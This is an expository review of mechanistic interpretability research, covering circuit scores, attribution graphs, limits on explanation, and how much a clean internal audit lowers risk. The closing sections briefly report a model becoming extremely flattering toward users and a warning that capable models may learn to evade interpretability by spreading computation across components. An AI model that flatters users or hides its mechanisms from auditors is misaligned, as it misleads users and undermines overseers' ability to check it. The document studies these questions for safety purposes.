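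The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, measures circuits at many sizes. A method ranks the network's connections by importance, and the benchmark records what percentage of the full model's performance remains as more of them are kept. One score averages this curve, and another averages its distance from 100%. The second is needed because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that lower the right answer's score, and a circuit at 120% is as far from matching the model as one at 80%. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients did well, as did methods that learn which connections to keep. The benchmark only compares ways of locating circuits, so a circuit that scores well may still be one that nobody can describe.

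Most of these scores also measure only a small part of the output, such as the difference between the model's outputs for two names. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026) looked for the part of a network that best approximates its full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small circuit that gets the answer right may therefore leave much of the model's output unexplained.

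### Removing the errors from a circuit

Attention heads often have several functions, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents instead. They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". They kept each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate node, so splitting activations into latents didn't change what the model computed.

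In a circuit of SAE latents and error nodes, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the comparison favours the latents, because a single error node can contain an entire vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues therefore tested the effect of removing error nodes. Removing those for the main activation vector severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, however many latents it included. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The SAE errors made up only 1 to 15% of the variance, but the model needed some of this unexplained activity to perform well.

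One study measured completeness by removing the circuit and testing whether the rest of the model could still do the task. Removing a few nodes eliminated that ability, even with all the error nodes still in place. This shows that those nodes are necessary, but it is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete. If a task takes five steps in a row, removing any one of them brings performance to zero, so a circuit containing only one step would pass this test.

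They limited the circuit they explained in detail to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable. It accounted for 21% of the model's performance relative to a baseline in which every node is set to its average value. The circuits with the best scores were larger.

### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to larger models by explaining one prompt at a time. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in 2024. The method has five steps:

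1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model's mistakes on it. At each layer and token position, an error node adds whatever the transcoder missed. The attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, are copied from the original model.
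4. Calculate the connections. Because the attention patterns are now fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and error nodes. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output, then label the remaining latents and group similar ones.

After step 3, the replacement model's output on the prompt exactly matches the original model's, but only because of the error nodes. Without them, the 18-layer replacement model picked the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

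### The two scores on a small graph

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so someone tracing an answer back through the graph has to stop there without learning where the node's contribution came from. The two standard scores measure how often this happens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for them. Each arrow's weight is its size, ignoring sign, divided by the total size of all arrows into the same node. The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its arrows.

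The replacement score is the share of path weight reaching the output that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph has these invented weights:

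| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | 50% "Texas" latent, 40% "say a capital" latent, 10% error |
| "Texas" latent | 66% the token "Dallas", 34% error |
| "Say a capital" latent | 70% the token "capital", 30% error |

Two paths start at tokens. The path through "Texas" has a weight of $0.5 \times 0.66 = 0.33$ and the path through "say a capital" has a weight of $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, so the replacement score is 0.61. The remaining 39% of path weight comes from error nodes: 10% directly, 17% through "Texas" and 12% through "say a capital".

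For completeness, the output node has a weight of 1 and the latents have their influence on it, 0.5 and 0.4:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.4 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 0.79.$$

It would be accurate to describe this graph as missing either 39% or 21%.

### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

Now suppose each path has an extra step. The "Texas" latent activates a second "Texas" latent in a later layer, which activates the output, and the same happens with "say a capital". Each new latent gets 80% of its input from the earlier one and 20% from an error node. The replacement score falls to $0.8 \times 0.61 \approx 0.49$, because each path now has one more step where some of the input comes from an error node. Completeness rises slightly, to 0.80, because the new nodes are about as well explained as the rest.

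Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer, using 10 million latents in both cases.

| | Replacement score | Completeness score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |

They list these numbers beside individual example prompts, so averages over many prompts may differ. The superposition survey by Shi and colleagues suggests that path length explains why the replacement score changed so much more than the completeness score. A rough calculation supports this. If every node gets a share $c$ of its input from non-error nodes and every path has $\ell$ steps, the replacement score is $c^\ell$. This gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the others, close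 to the reported values. Shortening the others' paths to 2.3 steps without improving completeness would raise their replacement score from 0.40 to 0.56.

Shorter paths may not always be an improvement. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps made up entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapsed the chain into latents in the first layer. This is much easier to read, but the original model may build up the signal over several layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph would then misrepresent the mechanism. Part of the cross-layer graph's higher score could come from leaving out steps that the model takes.

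### Scores from 2026

Newer transcoders score higher, at least on some models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training them, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues tested four transcoder designs on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same 100 prompts.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
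|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths to the output that don't pass through an error. So even with the same model and prompts, less unexplained variance doesn't guarantee a higher replacement score.

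The choice of prompts probably matters as much as the design. Zhuo and colleagues kept a prompt only if the model's prediction was correct but not too confident, and if the predicted token was rare and had not already appeared in the prompt. This removes trivial cases, but also every case in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt, and attribution graphs explain copying badly.

Despite its name, the replacement score doesn't measure how well the replacement model imitates the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups it with measures of reconstruction, and evaluates the replacement model as a whole with other measures, such as how often the most likely token stays the same. Results on those measures also vary widely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's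 top token 98.7% of the time on prompts from the study's own tasks. The figure for the 18-layer model was 50%, but the prompts were so different that we can't tell how much of the gap reflects better transcoders.

### What a high score can miss

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has arrows leading from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". A graph like this could have no error nodes and a replacement score of 1 without explaining how the model found the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how it determined that B was right.

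The scores also count every latent, whether or not anyone understands it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version that counts latents as explained only if they have been sorted into meaningful groups. Pruning also lowers completeness. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt to different sizes, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default of 55, and 0.58 with 27. They did not score the simplified diagrams they drew from the pruned graphs, because they had deliberately left out dull but necessary parts.

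A graph describes the corrected replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40%. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a single step than about a long chain of steps.

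### A quarter of the prompts

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. They call their published cases, which come from that quarter, "a biased sample" and add that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

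Some of the published cases are convincing. In the real version of the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Texas in the original model and activated those for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital, but we can learn little from it about how often the method works.

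The one-quarter figure is a rough judgment by the method's developers about prompts they chose themselves. Researchers usually prefer prompts with a recognisable solution, which would make the figure too high for ordinary text. The developers may also have tried unusually difficult prompts, which would make it too low. A random sample of real prompts, with "satisfying" defined in advance, would give a more reliable figure.

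Attribution graphs fail more on some prompts than on others. In one example, a user asked for malware, writing the request in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual text like this.

### Percentages of different wholes

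For the 18-layer model, the same transcoder has an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and changes the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. Completeness falls short by 20%, and error nodes account for 39% of path weight. Each of these figures could be called the unexplained share of the model.

Shi and colleagues point out that three published figures discussed as "dark matter" measure different things. At least 65% of the variance in activations is explained at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, 61% of path weight in the 18-layer model avoids error nodes, and about a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave graphs that people judged satisfying. These figures can't be ranked, so 65% against 61% doesn't mean that anyone understands Claude 3 Sonnet better than the 18-layer model. Their average of about 50% doesn't mean that half of any one thing is understood.

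Multiplying the 61% by the quarter of prompts that gave satisfying graphs wouldn't show how much is understood. Olshausen and Field could do a similar calculation for the visual cortex because their second share applied to the neurons counted in the first. The 61% was measured on a different model, not on the prompts that gave satisfying graphs. Even if it had been measured on those prompts, the product would count every unsatisfying graph as zero. The graph for "Aunt Sally" is unsatisfying, yet most of its path weight may run through latents that anyone can label.

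## Arguments that some of the network cannot be neatly described

Better tools may shrink many of the gaps described so far, but some researchers argue that part of what is left can never be explained, or at least not with current methods. Their arguments rest on four claims: short descriptions always leave something out, researchers may be describing the wrong parts, several descriptions can fit equally well, and some features are too rare to find.

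Gödel's incompleteness theorem is not one of these arguments, although people sometimes bring it up in this context. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. A network's answer to a prompt raises no such problem, because it comes from a finite number of arithmetic steps that anyone with the parameters can follow. But nobody knows whether those steps have a description short and familiar enough for a person to use.

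### Short descriptions make mistakes

The compression argument has three premises:

1. A person can only take in a short explanation.
2. The network's behaviour is so complicated that even the shortest program that reproduces it exactly is long.
3. Any explanation shorter than that program gives the wrong output for some input.

If all three are true, nobody can have an explanation that is both readable and exactly right.

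Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved a version of the third premise using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$, written $K(f)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation $g$ is also a program that predicts outputs, then

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some input } x,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is very short. If $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input, the two would be the same function, so the program for $g$ would also compute $f$. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for $f$, which is a contradiction.

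This result is certain because it follows almost directly from the definition, but it is weak because it guarantees only one wrong answer, possibly on gibberish that nobody will ever type. It also depends on the length of the function's shortest program, not the size of the parameter file. For example, a network with a billion parameters that has learned to add two numbers computes a function with a very short program. The second premise is plausible for a large language model, but nobody can quantify it, since no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program.

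A short explanation would do much worse on a function with no pattern at all. If a function gives a random yes or no for each string of $n$ bits, an exact description takes about $2^n$ bits, one for each input. Rao's proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% of that length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full length, but a program could store 90% of the answers, output "yes" for everything else, and be wrong on only about 5%. A trained network, however, has learned from patterns in its data, and we can't assume that explanations of it fail anywhere near as often as those of a random function.

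Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, added the quality of the AI system to the argument. Ignoring small terms, they proved that

$$\text{prediction loss} + \text{length of explanation} \;\ge\; \text{complexity of the right output},$$

where the loss and the complexity are averages, and the explanation is faithful enough for someone to calculate the system's output probabilities from it. The idea is that one could use those probabilities to compress the right outputs. An output with probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The explanation and the compressed output together are enough to recover the output, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description.

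They conclude that no explanation of a system that performs well in a complex environment can be both short and completely faithful, and that researchers should explain only the parts that matter for an application. The advice is sensible, but the inequality is a weak reason for it. Any output is a description of itself, so the right-hand side of the inequality can't be much more than the average length of an output. For a chatbot whose answers run to a page, the inequality can rule out only faithful explanations shorter than about a page.

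### What a shorter proof costs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured what is lost by simplifying descriptions of networks small enough to check completely. They trained 151 one-layer transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a simple method, in which an attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

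The researchers used this explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Most of each proof is a computation, which an accurate explanation shortens because someone who understands the network can check many inputs together instead of one at a time. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case. The table gives averages across the 151 networks.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
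|---|---|---|
| Every one of the 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst about their order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of cases, assuming the worst within each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up uncertain quantities | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower, so the explanation is clearly useful. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points.

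The small parts that a description leaves out cause much of the difficulty. In these networks, one pattern in the parameters almost entirely determines how much attention each number gets. It is about 600 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But the pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless.

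If 100 independent errors are each either $+1$ or $-1$, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but it could be 100. Ruling out 100 requires a reason why the errors mostly cancel, and there may be none except chance. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, readable explanation of why the total error stays small. Larger networks have many more places for errors to build up.

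The best reply to the compression argument is that the errors may occur where they don't matter. An explanation that only has to work near one input can be far simpler than one for the whole network. If a network's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, a single number predicts the output to within $\delta$ for every input within $\delta/L$ of that input. Another option, which Gross and colleagues suggest, is to settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case.

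In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to put limits on how much the details left out of a description of a network can matter. They would borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details they can ignore when describing a system at a larger scale. So far this is a research agenda. It isn't clear what should count as "small-scale" in a language model, since a network has no obvious equivalent of physical distance.

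The compression argument implies that part of a network will always be left unexplained, but only in a narrow sense. If a network is complicated enough, any explanation that a person can read will be wrong somewhere. The argument doesn't establish how often this will happen, or whether it will happen on inputs anyone cares about. The weak guarantees for small transformers, by contrast, might improve with a better way of handling the unexplained parts.

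### The parts may be the wrong ones

Much work with SAEs has assumed some form of the strong feature hypothesis, often without stating it. The hypothesis is that everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and that each direction has a meaning a person could understand on its own. If both claims were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the whole network.

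There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. But this doesn't show that a network contains nothing else, and several kinds of computation might not fit in a list of directions.

Some properties seem better described by a curve than by a direction. For example, times of the week might lie on a loop, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah argues that most existing methods would need little change to handle such features, provided that the features still combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. If they don't, he writes, it's "back to the drawing board". He also warns that the smaller directions around a curve may look like noise but be essential to its shape.

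Other directions may have no meaning outside the network. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could contain directions that do similar bookkeeping, and someone who read only the passages that activate them would have trouble working out what they were for.

A more serious possibility is that some of a network's knowledge isn't stored in any one place. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched through millions of continuations, even though no variable in the program holds the reason for the choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit and argued that any thinking system must have some. If a system had to look up a rule before doing anything, it would need another rule for applying the first one, and so on forever.

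The behaviour of SAEs adds to these doubts. A latent often splits into several when the SAE is made larger, and some latents disappear when the SAE is retrained with only its random starting point changed. An SAE with more latents also doesn't always describe the network better. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with five directions for colour and four for shape. A large SAE might learn one latent for each of the 20 combinations, which gives more latents to label but hides the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately.

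Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best reply to the argument from unstable latents. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. They prove that if the features occur in enough different combinations, no other set of directions can describe the activations as concisely. A smaller set would have to use at least twice as many features on some inputs. So if such features exist, there is a correct set for SAEs to find.

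They also proved that an SAE with too few latents should still learn the most common features instead of arbitrary mixtures, if it is trained well and allows a suitable number of active latents. On this theory, SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different text, should learn the same common features and differ mainly in the rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of latents matched. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%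 and usually close to zero.

In some cases, a feature disappeared as the SAEs grew and then came back. In the smallest SAE for one model, a latent for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of inputs that began with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of them, because a separate latent for "ab" was active instead. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back up to 95%, even though the SAE also had a separate latent for "ab". The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest one. Some splitting may therefore come from setting the limit on active latents too low, and not from anything in the network.

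These results make it less likely that latents are just accidents of training, but much of the argument still holds. About 30% of the smaller SAE's latents had no consistent match. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard, since two such directions share only about half of their squared length. Latents may also recur partly because of regularities in the text, which probably explain why labels fitted latents from random Pythia models so well.

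The choice of models matters too. An embedding model's final vector summarises a text, so it is a good place to look for properties of the text, but a less obvious place to look for counters or tacit knowledge, which would be in the steps leading up to it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next. They are more optimistic about curves, because they found that small groups of ordinary features could reproduce the curved arrangement of dates and colours.

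The argument implies that present methods will leave part of the network undescribed. If some computation is tacit, no list of labelled directions will ever be complete. But a different kind of description might still work. People understand the chess program quite well because they can describe how it searches, even though they can't point to its reason for preferring a move.

### Several explanations may fit equally well

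Two explanations of the same network might both pass every test and still contradict each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such pairs in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two inputs (A and B), two layers of three neurons, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", then checking whether either holds.

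The researchers first started from the network and looked for an algorithm. They tested every subset of neurons and connections as a network of its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

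They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could be carrying out each step. A match had to hold under interventions. If changing the result of a step would change the algorithm's answer, the corresponding change to the neurons had to change the network's answer in the same way. They found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

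Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the network and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithms. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the counts, at least up to four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity allows more than one explanation, and it gives some reason to hope that language models, which are trained to do many things, are less ambiguous than their size would suggest.

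In a test on a more realistic task, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that reproduced its answers. Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately even if a person would describe them the same way. But the two algorithms for XOR really are different, and both passed the intervention test.

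One practical reply is that we don't need to know which explanation is right if each correctly predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to changes. Physicists, for example, don't have to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this reply and the comparison with physics, and leave open whether an explanation has to be unique.

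The reply works if the explanations agree on every input and intervention that matters. This is easy to check for XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from a little added noise. Two explanations of a language model, however, could agree on every prompt anyone has tried and disagree on the next one. Researchers can find out which is wrong by testing a prompt on which they differ, but such a prompt is hard to find.

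Researchers could also rank the rival explanations, but not by simplicity alone, since it did not single out one explanation in these experiments. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity, since a better explanation should give a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Two explanations might still score equally well, and such proofs are hard to produce for anything larger than a toy network.

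Competing descriptions of how a network does something may sometimes all be partly right. GPT-2 small has backup attention heads that take over when other heads fail, so a description that covers only the main heads or only the backups is incomplete.

Each of the 85 circuits accounts for everything the XOR network does, so this argument, unlike the others, doesn't imply that any behaviour is left unexplained. It implies uncertainty about which explanation is right, because explaining 100% of the behaviour doesn't show that a circuit is the one the network actually uses.

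### Some features may be too rare to find

Olah's 2024 notes also contain the best-known argument about rare features. At the time, Anthropic had an SAE for one of its Claude models with about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that if each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, and that finding those rarer than some threshold might be "effectively impossible" without a breakthrough.

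The argument holds only if the network has a separate feature for each of these facts and an SAE can't learn very rare features with a practical amount of compute.

Some arithmetic supports the second premise. An SAE with 1.3 billion latents, a hundred times 13 million, would need about 11 trillion parameters to cover a single layer of a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, it would appear only about ten times in ten billion tokens of training data. If there were 1.3 billion features that rare, one or two of them would be active on an average token, so together they might account for some of the error that seems to level off as SAEs grow.

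The theory of Peng and colleagues points the same way. It guarantees that an SAE with $m$ latents will learn feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is active, the features are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. A feature is therefore safe only if it is common compared with all the features that don't fit in the SAE put together. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of features sure to be learned grows only with the square root of $m$, and doubling it takes four times as many latents. This is a pessimistic limit, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more.

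The first premise is more doubtful. A network may store a fact without having a separate feature for it. A city with 1,000 streets has up to 499,500 pairs of streets that could cross, but a network could represent a question about any pair by activating two of 1,000 street features. The parameters that combine those features could then store where the streets meet. So a model may store many more facts than it has features. Olah himself called the existence of so many rare features a possibility, and the notes are meant to be read like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

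People can still look for particular rare features, if they exist. Someone who suspects that a model has a feature for one coffee shop can write 1,000 prompts about that shop, and the feature will no longer be rare in that text. Training an SAE on text from one field does the same for the whole field, as the SAEs trained on clinical text did for medicine. But this only works for features that somebody thinks to look for.

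Present methods therefore miss some features because they are too rare. Olah wrote that a far more efficient kind of SAE didn't seem totally impossible, and such a method could find rarer features. Some features might still stay out of reach in practice, because researchers will always be limited in how much text they can process.

### The broader case for giving up

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that these problems are reason enough to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks. They compare large AI models to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should similarly start with large-scale patterns, such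 as directions that correspond to honesty, and use them to monitor and change a model's behaviour.

The compression argument also has an informal version. A leading model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can hold about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, the argument goes, the model could have been far smaller. Any summary short enough to read would also leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

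The point about unusual cases is a good answer to the assumption that an explanation's errors will be harmless. The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph is less convincing, because descriptions of many lengths in between could be useful. A 10,000-page handbook would contain about 30 megabytes of text, roughly 1/33,000 of a terabyte. Nobody could memorise it, but people could look things up in it, as they do in aircraft manuals. Someone who wants to know how a model handles one kind of request also doesn't need to explain the rest of the model.

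Hendrycks and Hiscott rely heavily on the field's record, describing its returns as "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in which researchers took months to identify a group of components for one task. Those components then did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers said they were giving SAEs lower priority, after SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. This record is a reason to doubt the methods tried so far, but it's weaker evidence that no method can work, since most of the failures have specific causes, such as using only one source of text.

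Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, responded to scepticism of this kind later the same year in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". He argues that they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He agrees that current approaches may turn out to be wrong, but takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

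Researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to a cell, as Potts says, but that access doesn't guarantee that the network has a short description. A table of random answers is also closed, deterministic and possible for people to build, yet it has no description much shorter than the table itself.

Potts conceded to the sceptics in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a latent to find the cause. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because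 he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

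## What the unexplained remainder means for a safety judgment

Suppose auditors examine a model's internals before its release, looking for a mechanism that would make it do something seriously harmful, such as deceive its users, and find nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find such a mechanism if the model had one.

### What a clean audit is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model contains a harmful mechanism, and let $d$ be the chance that the audit would reveal it. If the auditors never raise false alarms, they can get a clean result in two ways. Either the mechanism exists and they miss it, with probability $p(1-d)$, or it doesn't exist, with probability $1-p$. These add up to $1-pd$, so the risk that remains after a clean audit is

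$$P(\text{harmful mechanism} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Auditors can reveal a harmful mechanism only if they examine the part of the network that contains it and recognise it as harmful. Suppose that the risk $p$ before the audit is 10%, that the auditors cover 60% of the network, and that they recognise 80% of the harmful mechanisms in that part. Then the probability of detecting a harmful mechanism that is present is $d = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and a clean audit lowers the risk from 10% to 5.5%.

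Now suppose that harmful mechanisms are harder to describe than the rest of the network, so the auditors cover only 15% of them. Then $d$ is 0.12 and the risk after a clean audit is 8.9%, hardly lower than before the audit. In both cases, the auditors would report 60% coverage and no problems found.

A clean audit multiplies the odds that a network contains a harmful mechanism by $1-d$, where $d$ is the chance that the audit would detect such a mechanism if it existed. Lowering the risk from 10% to 1% requires a $d$ of about 0.91, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 0.991. Coverage alone isn't enough, because auditors who examined the entire network but recognised only 80% of harmful mechanisms would lower the risk from 10% to only 2.2%.

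False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring, because some harmless models don't get one. If the auditors wrongly flag 20% of harmless models, the risk in the first example rises from 5.5% to 6.7%.

### Coverage of the harmful part

The calculation uses the 60% figure as a guess at the chance that a harmful mechanism would be in the part the auditors covered. Average coverage is a poor guide to that chance. Suppose that 1% of a network's computation is of a kind that could be harmful. The auditors could average 60% coverage having covered all of that 1% or none of it, with coverage of the other 99% at 59.6% in the first case and 60.6% in the second.

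There are two reasons to expect that the explained share of a network's harmful mechanisms is lower than the explained share of the whole network. The shares would be about the same if harmful mechanisms were spread through the network like everything else, but some may be active only in unusual circumstances, and SAEs mostly learn common features. Harmful requests may also come in unusual text, like the scrambled request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace.

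Models might also come to hide such mechanisms. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that capable models may learn to resist interpretability methods once those methods are public or in use, for example by spreading a computation across many components.

Auditors could also understand more of the harmful part than average, since they look for harm on purpose. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks models have some clean structure and a long tail of messy special cases. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, though he isn't sure. One reason to agree is that deceiving people over many steps takes planning, and a model would probably plan deception with the same well-developed parts it uses for other plans.

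A targeted search works only if the labels identify the right features. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that, after a round of safety training, examines 1,000 SAE features chosen for their relevance to malicious behaviour. The team finds none that contribute to deception and concludes that the model is now safer. But a feature with a harmless description can still influence deceptive behaviour, and the team would not have examined it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a real example of such a mismatch in the business feature that moved a model's output towards war.

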